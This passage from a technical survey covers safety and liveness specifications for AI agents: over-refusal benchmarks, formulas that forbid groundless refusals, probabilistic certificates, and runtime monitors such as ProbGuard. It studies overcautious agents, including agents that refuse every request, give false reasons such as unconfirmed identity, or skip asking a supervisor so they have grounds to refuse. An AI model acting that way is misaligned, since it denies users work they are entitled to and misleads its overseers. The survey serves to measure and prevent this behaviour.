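The agent that always refuses is the best of the six when judged only by the middle column. The last column also shows that safer agents do not necessarily fail legitimate users more often. Mistral Large 3 had the worst result of all 13 models in both columns, while GPT-5.6 Sol did well in both. The benchmark's separate figures for unnecessary refusals are harder to interpret. On the safe twins, Llama-3.3-70B has an unnecessary refusal rate of 9% and a completion rate of 98%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same runs.

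Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used a similar design with 144 scenarios in personnel management and computer administration. In 120 of them, the agent should stop because something is missing. A user might write "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. The other 24 scenarios supply what was missing, so the agent should go ahead. The *safety rate* is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and the *usability rate* is the share of safe scenarios in which it completed the task without unnecessary friction. The table gives the results for four of the seven models, first without any policy on when to stop and then with such a policy in the prompt:

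| Model | Safety, no policy | Usability, no policy | Safety, policy in prompt | Usability, policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 70.8% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 29.2% | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 91.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe scenarios. Reporting only its safety rate would have shown a large improvement. GPT-5.4-mini improved in both safety and usability, so the policy does not necessarily reduce usability. When software outside the model checked each tool call instead, all seven models reached safety rates of at least 87.5% and usability rates of at least 75%. Each safe scenario changes the usability rate by about four percentage points, so small differences in usability between models mean little.

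These results also show why the two rates should stay separate. If they were combined into the share of all 144 scenarios in which the agent behaved correctly, an agent that stopped every time would score 83% (120 of 144). None of the seven models scored that high without the external checks, with or without the policy in the prompt.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong basis for judging agents. A chatbot can prevent harm by withholding harmful text, but an agent's action is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted, and the right response is usually to do the task with less authority. For example, two agents may both tidy a folder, one with a tool that can reach only that folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. A score based on whether the agent refused would be the same for both. They regard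 refusal as the extreme case in which the agent limits the scope of its action to nothing.

They propose judging separately whether the agent did what the user intended (*competence*), stayed within the authority granted (*restraint*), and avoided obeying an attacker (*resistance*). An agent that does nothing has perfect restraint and resistance but no competence. They also cite evidence that training models to resist attacks can produce such agents. In one earlier study, models with this training failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

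Li and Zhao consider excessive authority the main danger, because in another study frontier models without such training abstained in under 1.5% of cases. But Claude Opus 4.6 had low usability without any added policy, which shows that some models are too cautious, at least on tasks that involve sensitive records and commitments. Li and Zhao's definition counts an action as aligned only if it has all three qualities, including competence, which means accomplishing what the requester intended. Taken literally, this definition excludes a correct refusal of a malicious request.

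### Requiring the agent to act

Manna and Pnueli fix the mutual-exclusion specification by adding the missing liveness property. The matching requirement for the refund agent is G (request → F reply). An agent that only waits violates this requirement if a customer ever sends a request.

Not every liveness property rules out inaction. An agent that does nothing satisfies "retries eventually stop", and an agent that never pays satisfies "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt". To rule out inaction, the requirement has to start from an event outside the agent's control, such as a customer's request, and the agent must not be able to void it by making an assumption false. Even then, an agent can satisfy G (request → F reply) by replying "no" to everyone. A monitor also needs a deadline before it can report a breach.

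Another remedy is to require a witness run before deployment. For the payment rule, the developer would have to show a run in which the agent pays after an approval. This rules out an agent that cannot pay at all, but it shows only that payment is possible, so an agent that pays one customer in a thousand can still pass. When a policy avoids the situation a rule governs, Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force that situation. In the Taxi task, this would mean starting some runs with the maintenance warning already on.

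Paired tests such as the safe twins go further by measuring how often the agent acts when it should. They estimate this rate over the chosen scenarios but do not prove anything about every run. A shop also needs to decide how bad inaction is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) separate beneficial from detrimental agents at the *baseline value*, the value the world would attain if nobody deployed an agent. An agent that refuses every request is near this baseline if the shop's staff keep answering customers as before, but below it if the shop has reassigned its staff because it now has an agent.

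### "Completed or refused with a reason"

A developer may object that an agent should not have to carry out every request, since refusal is sometimes right. The natural concession is to require that every permitted request be completed or refused with a reason:

G (permitted → F (complete ∨ refuse with a reason))

This wording again allows an agent that does nothing useful. An agent can satisfy it by telling every customer "I could not confirm your identity", even those who have just proved their identity, because the formula doesn't require the stated reason to be true.

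Measures of refusal quality can have the same weakness. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report an *informed refusal rate*, the share of an agent's stops in which it names the unmet condition. They calculate it only on the hazardous scenarios, where a condition really is unmet, so it does not capture invented reasons for stopping in the safe ones. An agent that stopped every time and named the right missing item in each hazardous scenario would score 100% on both safety and informed refusal. Only its usability rate, 0%, would reveal the problem. They consider an agent that achieves perfect safety by refusing everything to be broken rather than safe, and insist on reporting all three rates together.

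A better specification separates the duty to respond from the right to refuse. Suppose the shop lists the conditions for a refund, and *unmet* is true of a request when one of those conditions fails:

G (request → F (complete ∨ refuse)) ∧ G (refuse → unmet)

If identifiers match each answer to its request, the agent has to complete any request whose conditions are all met, because it must respond and may not refuse. The added half of the requirement, which forbids refusing such a request, is a safety property. An agent that always refuses violates it at the first groundless refusal. The log up to and including that refusal is a bad prefix, so a monitor can report the unnecessary refusal.

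This works only if something other than the agent determines whether a condition is unmet. A program can check whether a required field is empty or whether the order is too old. Deciding whether a customer's message amounts to consent takes judgement, and for this Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used a separate language model that had no access to the agent's reasoning.

The agent must also not be able to create its own grounds for refusal. If "no approval" is on the list, the agent can skip asking the supervisor and then truthfully refuse because it has no approval, much as the robot supervisor escaped its duty by not retrying. The agent should be allowed to refuse on this ground only after the supervisor has said no or has not answered within a fixed time. If the shop only required the agent to ask first, the agent could ask and then refuse at the next step.

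## Safety and liveness of agents that behave randomly

A language model usually chooses its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same refund request can lead to different actions on different days. If even one possible run contains an unapproved payment, the agent lacks the property "never pay before approval", however unlikely that run is. A developer may therefore replace "every run satisfies P" with

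Pr(P) ≥ p

which says that P holds with probability at least p, for example 99%. Over long runs, this change can make safety harder to achieve than liveness.

### Small risks and repeated attempts

Suppose the refund agent has a 0.1% chance of making an unapproved payment at each step, whatever happened before. The probability that it makes no unapproved payments in n steps is 0.999^n. Suppose also that a payment through an unreliable bank has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^n.

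| Steps or attempts | No violation, at 0.1% risk per step | At least one success, at 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 40% |
| 60 | 94% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | over 99.99% |
| endless | 0 | 1 |

An agent that almost never breaks the rule will break it eventually, while a payment that usually fails will eventually succeed.

"With probability one" is still weaker than "on every run", because runs in which every attempt fails are possible, even though they have probability zero. Randomness here replaces a fairness assumption. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) uses a general result of this kind, Orey's theorem. Suppose that whenever a customer is waiting, the agent has at least some fixed positive chance of eventually replying. Then, with probability one, if customers are waiting infinitely often, the agent replies infinitely often.

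Both calculations depend on their assumptions. If the payment has the wrong account number, all 60 attempts fail. If 5% of payments have the right number and always succeed, and the rest always fail, making 60 attempts is no more likely to succeed than making one.

The risk can also change over time. Let the risks at successive steps be r₁, r₂, r₃, …, independent and each below one. The agent avoids a violation forever with probability

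(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) …

The chance of never having a violation is positive exactly when r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than one half. The chance of a violation after that step is at most their sum, and the agent has a positive chance of getting through the finitely many earlier steps without one. If the sum is infinite, the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(r₁ + … + rₙ)), because 1 − r ≤ e^(−r), and this bound tends to zero.

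If the risks on successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the agent survives n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), so the risks shrink too slowly for it to have any chance of surviving forever. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it survives forever with probability 1/2. Likewise, if the chances of success on successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, all the attempts fail with probability 1/2.

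### Safety and liveness for probability trees

A threshold such as "at most 1%" applies to all of an agent's runs together. *Probably Safe or Live*, by Katoen, Song and Zhang, therefore defines properties as sets of infinite trees of possible futures, with a probability on each branch. Safety and liveness keep their usual definitions, except that a tree cut off at a finite depth replaces the finite log.

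Their examples translate to the refund agent as follows:

| Requirement | Class |
|---|---|
| The chance of ever paying without approval is at most 1% | safety |
| The chance of ever paying without approval is below 1% | neither |
| The chance of ever replying is at least 99% | liveness |
| With a chance of at least 99%, no payment comes until approval, and approval comes | neither |

If the total chance of an unapproved payment is more than 1%, violating "at most 1%", then the chance within n steps already exceeds 1% for some n, so a finite part of the tree is enough to prove the violation. But suppose the chance that the first such payment comes at step n is 1% × 2^(−n). The total is exactly 1%, which violates "below 1%". Yet the chance within any finite number of steps is less than 1%, and the agent could still comply by making no more payments, so no finite part of the tree is enough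 to prove this violation.

A finite counterexample here is a collection of finite paths whose combined probability is too high, which no single log can show.

The decomposition theorem still holds, with the same proof. For the last requirement in the table, the safety part is "(¬pay) W approve has probability at least 99%", which keeps the threshold and drops only the requirement that approval eventually come.

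The paper also states, incorrectly, that the intersection of two liveness properties is a liveness property unless it is empty. The earlier split of "never pay" into two liveness properties gives a counterexample. "With probability one the agent never pays, or with probability one it ends in endless waits" is a liveness property, and so is the version with endless replies. Their intersection is "with probability one the agent never pays", which is not empty but is not a liveness property either, because a payment at the first step already violates it.

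### Certificates that work on average

A *supermartingale certificate* is the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant or a ranking function, but its condition only has to hold on average rather than on every step. It assigns a number V to each state so that the expected value of V after the next step stays within a certain limit. Checking this condition one step at a time is enough to draw a conclusion about the whole run.

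**Bounding the chance of a bad event.** To show that a violation is unlikely, V must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every bad state.
- Until the agent reaches a bad state, the expected next value of V is no greater than its current value.

Suppose that at each step of an open refund case, the agent makes an unapproved payment with probability 0.1%, closes the case safely with probability 9.9%, and otherwise continues. Let V be 1 after an unapproved payment, 0 after a safe closure and 0.01 while the case is open. From an open case, the expected next value is

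0.001 × 1 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

so V does not rise on average. After any number of steps, its expected value is still at most 0.01. That expected value is at least the probability that a violation has happened, because V is 1 in that case and never negative. The chance of a violation is therefore at most 1%, however long the case stays open. In general, as *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the largest value of V among the starting states bounds the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

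If the case never closed, the last condition would require V ≥ 0.001 + 0.999V in the open state. This gives V ≥ 1, so V gives no useful bound, as the first calculation suggests.

The agent reaches the goal with probability one if V is non-negative and falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step before the goal. The expected number of steps is then at most V(start)/ε. For the payment with a 5% chance of success, V can be set to 20 before success and 0 afterwards. The expected next value is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so V falls by one on average, and the agent needs at most 20 attempts on average.

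V may also rise on some steps. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. On each step it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so it can serve as V.

Some goals that an agent reaches with probability one cannot be proved with this kind of certificate. Abate and Ichtchenko describe a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler eventually goes into debt with probability one, but the expected number of tosses before that happens is infinite. A certificate of this kind would prove that the expected number is finite, so none can exist for this example.

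### Certificates for the higher classes

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced certificates for reactivity, and so for all of linear temporal logic. Take the requirement "if requests never stop, replies never stop". The certificate V must fall by at least ε on average at each request, may rise at a reply, and must not rise on average at any other event. Since V falls on average at requests and can rise on average only at replies, with probability one only finitely many requests can occur without a reply in between.

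The original version limits how far V may rise at a reply. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) gives a simple program for which this limit is too strict. The program counts down from n to zero, increases n by one and starts again. It satisfies "if the countdown steps never stop, the restarts never stop", but each restart needs a larger rise in V than the last. Kura and Unno removed the limit, which made the certificate strong enough for this program. They also defined a certificate that exists whenever such a requirement holds with probability one. It assigns a probability distribution to each state instead of a number, which makes it hard to find automatically.

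Abate and Ichtchenko obtained a similar guarantee with ordinary numbers, for systems whose states can be listed one after another. They split each reactivity requirement into problems of reaching a region with probability one and problems of staying in it. Their example of a gambler shows why this split helps. Once in debt, the gambler plays with a coin that wins with probability (1 − ε)/2, and returns to solvency with probability at most (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 82% for ε = 0.1. Each spell of debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of lasting forever, so with probability one, some spell eventually does. The gambler then satisfies the persistence property "from some point on the gambler is always in debt".

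These certificates prove that a requirement holds with probability one. To prove that it holds with at least some lower probability, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety certificate with a liveness certificate. The safety certificate bounds the chance of ever leaving a chosen region. The liveness certificate shows that, with probability one, the system either leaves the region or visits the target infinitely often. The chance of visiting the target infinitely often is therefore at least the chance of staying in the region forever.

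In their example, a point starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1. If it ever passes 100, it stops for good. The requirement is that it visit the numbers at or below zero infinitely often. For the safety certificate we can use x − 100, which starts at −97 or below, falls by 0.5 per step on average and changes within a range of length 3. Their formula bounds the chance of ever passing 100 by

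exp(8 × 0.5 × (−97) / 3²) ≈ 2 × 10^(−19)

so the point meets the requirement with a probability extremely close to one.

### Neural certificates and changed conditions

Neural networks can also serve as supermartingale certificates. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains the controller and the certificate together, using the same cycle of training and checking as other neural certificates.

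A certificate is harder to check when the required probability is high. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), for a required probability of p, the certificate must be 1/(1 − p) times as large in unsafe states as at the start. For 99.9999%, that ratio is a million, so the certificate has to be very steep, and checking it takes a finer grid of sample points. Taking the logarithm turns a factor of a million into a difference of about 14. Using this approach in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) consistently verified controllers at probabilities up to 99.9999%.

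All these proofs assume that the transition probabilities are correct, so Giacobbe and colleagues monitor the certificate after deployment, using an imaginary bet. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each step. For the robot, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so if the chance of slipping is 1/4, the expected score is zero and the wealth does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the chance of slipping rose to 1/2 and stayed there, a monitor that always staked half its wealth would typically raise the alarm after about 30 steps.

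An alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still reach its target. For example, if a slope raises the chance of slipping to 35%, the robot still moves 0.003 closer per step on average, less than the 0.005 the certificate requires.

### What an agent can learn from finite data

In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that only some temporal-logic formulas allow a guarantee that, after a reasonable amount of data, the learned behaviour will probably be close to the best possible in any environment. These are the formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "reply within three steps of the start".

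Their counterexample uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. Suppose the refund agent can send a payment by route A or route B, and each attempt has an effect only with a small probability p. In one environment, when an attempt has an effect, route A pays the customer and route B permanently closes the account. In the other, these effects are swapped. An agent that always uses the right route eventually pays the customer with probability one, while an agent that always uses the wrong route never does.

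Until the agent sees one of the rare effects, it can only guess. Its chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts give a chance of 0.1%. The chance is close to zero for any N the developer chooses if p is small enough. To be right with 90% confidence, an algorithm needs at least about 1,600 attempts when p is 0.1%, and at least about 1.6 million when p is one in a million.

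The safety property "never close the account" also fails in these environments, so choosing safety over liveness does not help. Adding a deadline does not always help either, since "answer every request within three steps" still applies to an endless series of requests.

The result depends on requiring a guarantee for every environment. If the developer knows a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, the agent can gather enough data to rule out rarer effects. The developer can also avoid the result by changing the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a positive result for objectives whose value a program can compute to any desired accuracy from a long enough prefix. Discounted rewards qualify because later events count for less and less, but the agent then optimizes a substitute for the original objective. The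 paper describes several methods that turn a temporal formula into rewards with adjustable settings, and notes that they match the original formula only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

A developer with a model of the environment can also check the policy after training. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy satisfies a formula with probability one, its expected discounted reward can be turned into a certificate, given suitable rewards. For the payment with a 5% chance of success, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step after success, the expected discounted reward is 10 after success and about 3.1 before it. Subtracting this from 10 gives a certificate of 0 after success and about 6.9 before it. Until the payment succeeds, the certificate falls by about 0.34 per step on average. The researchers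 tested the method in a small grid world on requirements from across Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. They calculated the values exactly, so the tests do not show how well the method works with learned estimates.

### Predicting a language-model agent's violations

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the chance of a future violation while an agent is working. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often each combination follows another in recorded runs. These frequencies define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. During a run, the system calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

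They tested it on a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini. In one mode the system stopped the agent, and in the other it added a warning to the prompt:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

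At a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent lowered the rate of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points but also lowered the task completion rate by 49 points. Warning the agent lowered the unsafe rate by 27 points, a relative reduction of 65.37%, and the completion rate by 12. Like a refusal message from an enforcer, a warning lets the agent look for another way to do the task.

Wang and Wei also tested the system on driving software that uses no language model. The system predicted every violation. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning.

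The probabilities are rough estimates. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs for each household task, but they calculated that at least 530 are needed to be 95% confident that the error is at most 0.1. That calculation also assumes that the few recorded facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the agent behaves differently after a warning, but the warning is not among the recorded facts, more data will not correct the estimate.

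The estimate also depends on the time horizon. In a finite Markov chain where an unsafe state always remains reachable, the chance of avoiding it forever is zero from every state, so the system would intervene at every step. The estimate is useful only if tasks end safely in the model or the calculation covers only a fixed period. Dantas and colleagues note that runtime monitoring of language-model agents provides guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

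### How much violation-free runs prove

Suppose a developer tests the agent on n independent runs and sees no violations. If the true risk per run is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)^n. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every r for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining risk satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

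| Clean runs | Upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The bound holds only if the test runs are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, and if the developer would notice every violation. Zhu and Wang constructed their 48 clean cases of plan drift, so those cases don't support the bound of about 6% that a random sample would. The bound also covers only runs of the tested length, since a longer run gives the agent more chances to break the rule. To apply the bound to "eventually reply", the developer has to set a deadline first.

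Even a valid bound on the risk per run gives little assurance about heavy use. After 3,000 clean runs, a risk of 0.1% per run is still plausible. At that risk, the chance that all runs are clean is 37% for the next 1,000 and only 5% for the next 3,000.

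## Safety and liveness for numerical scores

A run either satisfies "never pay before approval" or violates it. Other requirements give each run a number, such as the total cost, the longest time any customer waited, the average reward per step, or the smallest margin by which spending stayed under its limit. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç extended safety and liveness to such numbers in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*. Below, a *score* f assigns a number f(σ) to each run σ. Higher is better, so costs and waiting times are written as negative numbers.

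### Definitions

Consider claims of the form "this run will score at least v". A score is *safe* if a finite log refutes every such claim that is false:

∀σ, ∀v: f(σ) < v → (∃i ≥ 0: sup_β f(σ[..i]β) < v)

Here sup_β is the highest score that continuations of the log can reach or approach. Let ⊤ be the top score. A score is *live* if every run below the top has at least one false claim that no finite log refutes:

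∀σ: f(σ) < ⊤ → (∃v > f(σ): ∀i ≥ 0: sup_β f(σ[..i]β) ≥ v)

Both definitions reduce to the original ones when the only values are 0 and 1. A run then scores 1 if it is in P and 0 otherwise. The only claim that can be false is that a run outside P will score at least 1. A log refutes this claim if every continuation of the log scores 0, which makes the log a bad prefix. The score is therefore safe exactly when every run outside P has a bad prefix, and live exactly when P has no bad prefixes.

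*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) proves that a numerical score is safe exactly when, for every threshold v, the runs that score at least v form an ordinary safety property. For example, if the score is minus the longest wait, the runs that score at least −3 are those that answer every request within three steps.

A score is *co-safe* if an observer can refute every false claim of the form "this run will score at most v" from a finite log. The upper bound that an observer can calculate from the log falls towards the final value for a safe score, while the lower bound rises towards it for a co-safe score.

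### Three scores on one run

Take the run

request, approve, pay, reply, request, wait, reply, wait, wait, …

and score it in three ways. The first score is the longest wait from a request to its reply. The second is a discounted reward, in which a reply at event n earns 1/2ⁿ. The third is the long-run share of events that are replies. The table shows what the final value can still be.

| Log so far | Longest wait, in steps | Discounted reward | Long-run share of replies |
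|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | at least 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 events | at least 3 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 events | at least 3 | 0.063 to 0.125 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 events | at least 3 | 0.070 to 0.078 | 0 to 1 |

**Longest wait.** After "request, approve, pay", the reply can come at event 4 at the earliest, so the longest wait is at least three steps. The second customer waits only two steps, which doesn't change the longest wait. The longest wait is a safe score when written as a negative number and co-safe when written as a plain number of steps, because reversing the order swaps the two classes. No log puts an upper limit on the longest wait, since a later customer might never get an answer.

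**Discounted reward.** The replies at events 4 and 7 contribute 1/16 + 1/128 ≈ 0.070 to the score. After n events, later replies can add at most 1/2ⁿ in total, so the log so far gives both a lower and an upper bound on the final score. Boker and colleagues call a score *discounting* if, for any tolerance, some fixed number of events determines the final value to within that tolerance. They prove that a score with a bounded range is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe.

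**Long-run share.** Replies make up 2/7 of the first seven events. The run then contains only waits, so its long-run share is 0. If the agent had instead replied forever, the share would have been 1. No log narrows the range of possible long-run shares. The same holds for any score that does not depend on a finite beginning of the run. Boker and colleagues show that every such score is live and also *co-live*, the mirror image of live.

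A temporary failure also doesn't change a long-run average. An agent that ignores every customer for a month and then returns to normal has the same long-run share as one that never stopped answering. Conversely, in the earlier run where each customer waits one step longer than the one before, the agent answers everyone but the average wait is infinite.

Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy also carries over to numerical scores. A score is safe exactly when it can be computed by assigning a number to every finite log and taking the smallest number among the run's prefixes, just as a safety property requires all prefixes to be in a set. It is co-safe exactly when it can be computed by taking the largest number instead. The lower and upper limits of the sequence of numbers, which ignore any finite number of outliers, correspond to persistence and response respectively. The match is incomplete because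 Boker and colleagues could prove only one direction of the expected link between lower limits and countable combinations of safe scores.

### What discounting costs

Discounting lets an observer predict a score early because late events barely affect it. In an example from *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, a run that obeys a safety rule scores 1, and a run whose shortest bad prefix has n events scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ. An unapproved payment lowers the score to 0.75 at event 2, but only to 0.999 at event 10. A discount factor closer to 1 gives late violations more weight, but the observer has to wait longer to predict the score. If each event counts 99% as much as the one before, the observer needs 459 events to know the score to within 1% of its full range.

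A narrow range may still leave a yes-or-no question open. Suppose the shop asks whether the discounted reward will be at least 0.5, and the log is one wait followed by replies. After n events, the final score lies between 0.5 − 1/2ⁿ and 0.5. It will be exactly 0.5 if the replies never stop, and less if the agent ever does anything else. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact verdicts on discounted sums have no fixed maximum delay in general. A maximum delay exists if the monitor is allowed to err when the true value is within a tolerance ε of the threshold. In this example, it is six events for ε = 0.01.

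They also consider agents that act at random. A shop may want to know such an agent's underlying tendency to reply rather than its results in one run. A discounted average effectively draws on a limited number of events, so some statistical error remains even with endless observation. Their formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a discount factor of 0.9, and about ±0.10 for a factor of 0.99.

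An ordinary monitor for an "infinitely often" requirement would report "not yet known" forever, so *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) proposes monitors that numerically estimate how well the run is doing. A falling estimate can be a useful warning, but it does not bound the outcome.

### Splitting a score

The 1985 decomposition theorem has a numerical version, with the minimum in place of the intersection. The safety closure of f gives each run the limit of the upper bounds that its prefixes allow:

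cl(f)(σ) = inf_i sup_β f(σ[..i]β)

For every score f there is a live score g such that, on every run,

f(σ) = min(cl(f)(σ), g(σ))

The proof sets g(σ) to ⊤ wherever f and its closure agree, and to f(σ) elsewhere.

Boker and colleagues illustrate this with a score that combines a limit on the longest response time with the average response time. A similar score for the refund agent is the long-run share of replies if the agent never pays before approval, and 0 otherwise. A log without an unapproved payment can continue with endless replies, so its upper bound is 1. After an unapproved payment, the bound is 0. The closure is therefore 1 for runs that obey the payment rule and 0 for the others. For g, we can use the long-run share of replies without the payment condition.

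| Run | Closure | Share of replies | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| obeys the rule, replies at a quarter of events | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| breaks the rule, replies at half of events | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The g from the proof is slightly different, since it assigns 1 to every run that breaks the rule. As with the Boolean theorem, the safe part is fixed, but more than one live part is possible.

### Approximate safety

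A score is *α-safe* if, whenever a run scores below v, some finite log is enough to determine that the final score will be below v + α. Equivalently, the closure is never more than α above the score. A score is *β-co-safe* if, whenever a run scores above v, some finite log is enough to determine that the final score will be above v − β. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* proves that if a real-valued score is both, then for every δ > α + β a finite-state monitor can stay within δ of the correct value.

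The proof shows that only finitely many logs leave a gap of δ or more between the highest and lowest possible final scores. If there were infinitely many, some infinite run would have only such logs as prefixes, because there are finitely many kinds of event. On that run, the limits of the upper and lower bounds would differ by at least δ. But the upper limit is at most α above the score and the lower limit is at most β below it, so they differ by at most α + β, which is less than δ. The monitor needs a state for each of these logs, and it can freeze its estimate as soon as the run leaves this set.

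According to the paper's abstract, monitoring can be arbitrarily precise for any finite α and β, but the theorem guarantees this only when both are zero, as for the discounted reward. With δ = 0.1, the monitor for that reward can stop updating after four events. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for replying infinitely often makes the score 0.1-safe and 0.1-co-safe, so the theorem then covers only errors above 0.2. No estimate from a finite log is guaranteed to be closer than 0.05 to the final score, because a finite log can't show whether the bonus will be earned.

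### Scores from automata

A *quantitative automaton* is a finite automaton with a number on every move and a rule for combining the numbers along a run. If a run can take several paths, the best one counts. Boker and colleagues worked out how hard it is to classify these scores:

| Rule for combining the numbers | Is the score safe? | Memory needed to check safety |
|---|---|---|
| smallest number, discounted sum | always | none |
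| largest number, lower limit, upper limit | sometimes | polynomial |
| long-run average | sometimes | at most exponential |

Checking liveness takes polynomial memory for all of these rules, and splitting an automaton into a safe and a live one takes polynomial time. It is surprising that safety can be decided for averages, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two such automata give the same scores. But checking safety only requires comparing an automaton with its closure, whose numbers eventually stop changing, and this special case is decidable.

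The closure is easy to build from the earlier automaton, whose states are *open*, *approved* and *breached*. In the first two states, each reply gets a 1 and every other event gets a 0. In *breached*, every event gets a 0. The long-run average of these numbers is the score from the decomposition example. The best score still possible is 1 from *open* and *approved*, and 0 from *breached*. Replacing the number on each move with the best score still possible after it, and scoring the run by the smallest of these numbers instead of the long-run average, gives the closure.

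*QuAK* (2024) presents software for these checks, and *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (2025) also covers the decomposition. *Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (2026) adds support for automata that start other automata, for example to measure each customer's wait.

### Robustness scores

*Signal temporal logic* applies temporal formulas to quantities that vary over time, such as a temperature or an account balance. Its *robustness score* measures how far a run is from violating a formula, or from satisfying it if the score is negative. The score of "x ≤ c" at one moment is c − x. "And" takes the minimum of two scores, and "or" takes the maximum. G takes the smallest score over time, and F takes the largest.

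Suppose the refund agent may spend at most $500 in total, and its total spending rises to $120, then $310, then $480. The margins are 380, 190 and 20, so the robustness of G (spent ≤ 500) is the smallest of these, 20. If the agent had spent $530 in total, the robustness would be −30.

Robustness is one way of turning a formula into a score, and the safety and liveness classification applies to the resulting score. The score of G (spent ≤ 500) is safe because it is a minimum over time, and the score of "the balance eventually reaches $1,000" is co-safe because it is a maximum over time.

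Robustness works less well for the shop's other rules. "Never pay before approval" concerns events that either happen or do not, so it has no natural margin. The time between approval and payment is a poor substitute, because a payment one minute after approval is no closer to a violation than a payment an hour after it. The minimum can also compare unlike quantities, such as dollars and minutes, so the result depends on the chosen units. Since only the worst moment counts, going $30 over a daily limit once scores the same as doing so every day.

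### Adding a ban and a goal

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning often combine everything they want into one reward. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for each completed refund and loses 10 for each unapproved payment. An agent that completes 20 refunds without a violation scores 20, while one that completes 35 refunds but makes one unapproved payment scores higher, at 25. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would only increase the number of refunds needed to offset a violation.

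Decomposing the sum gives no useful safety part. If refunds can continue without limit, the total can still grow beyond any threshold after any log, however many violations the log contains. The upper bound is therefore infinite after every log, and the closure doesn't distinguish runs that obey the payment rule from runs that break it. With the minimum, a single violation fixes the score at 0. The total is also ambiguous, since 25 could mean 25 refunds without a violation or 35 with one.

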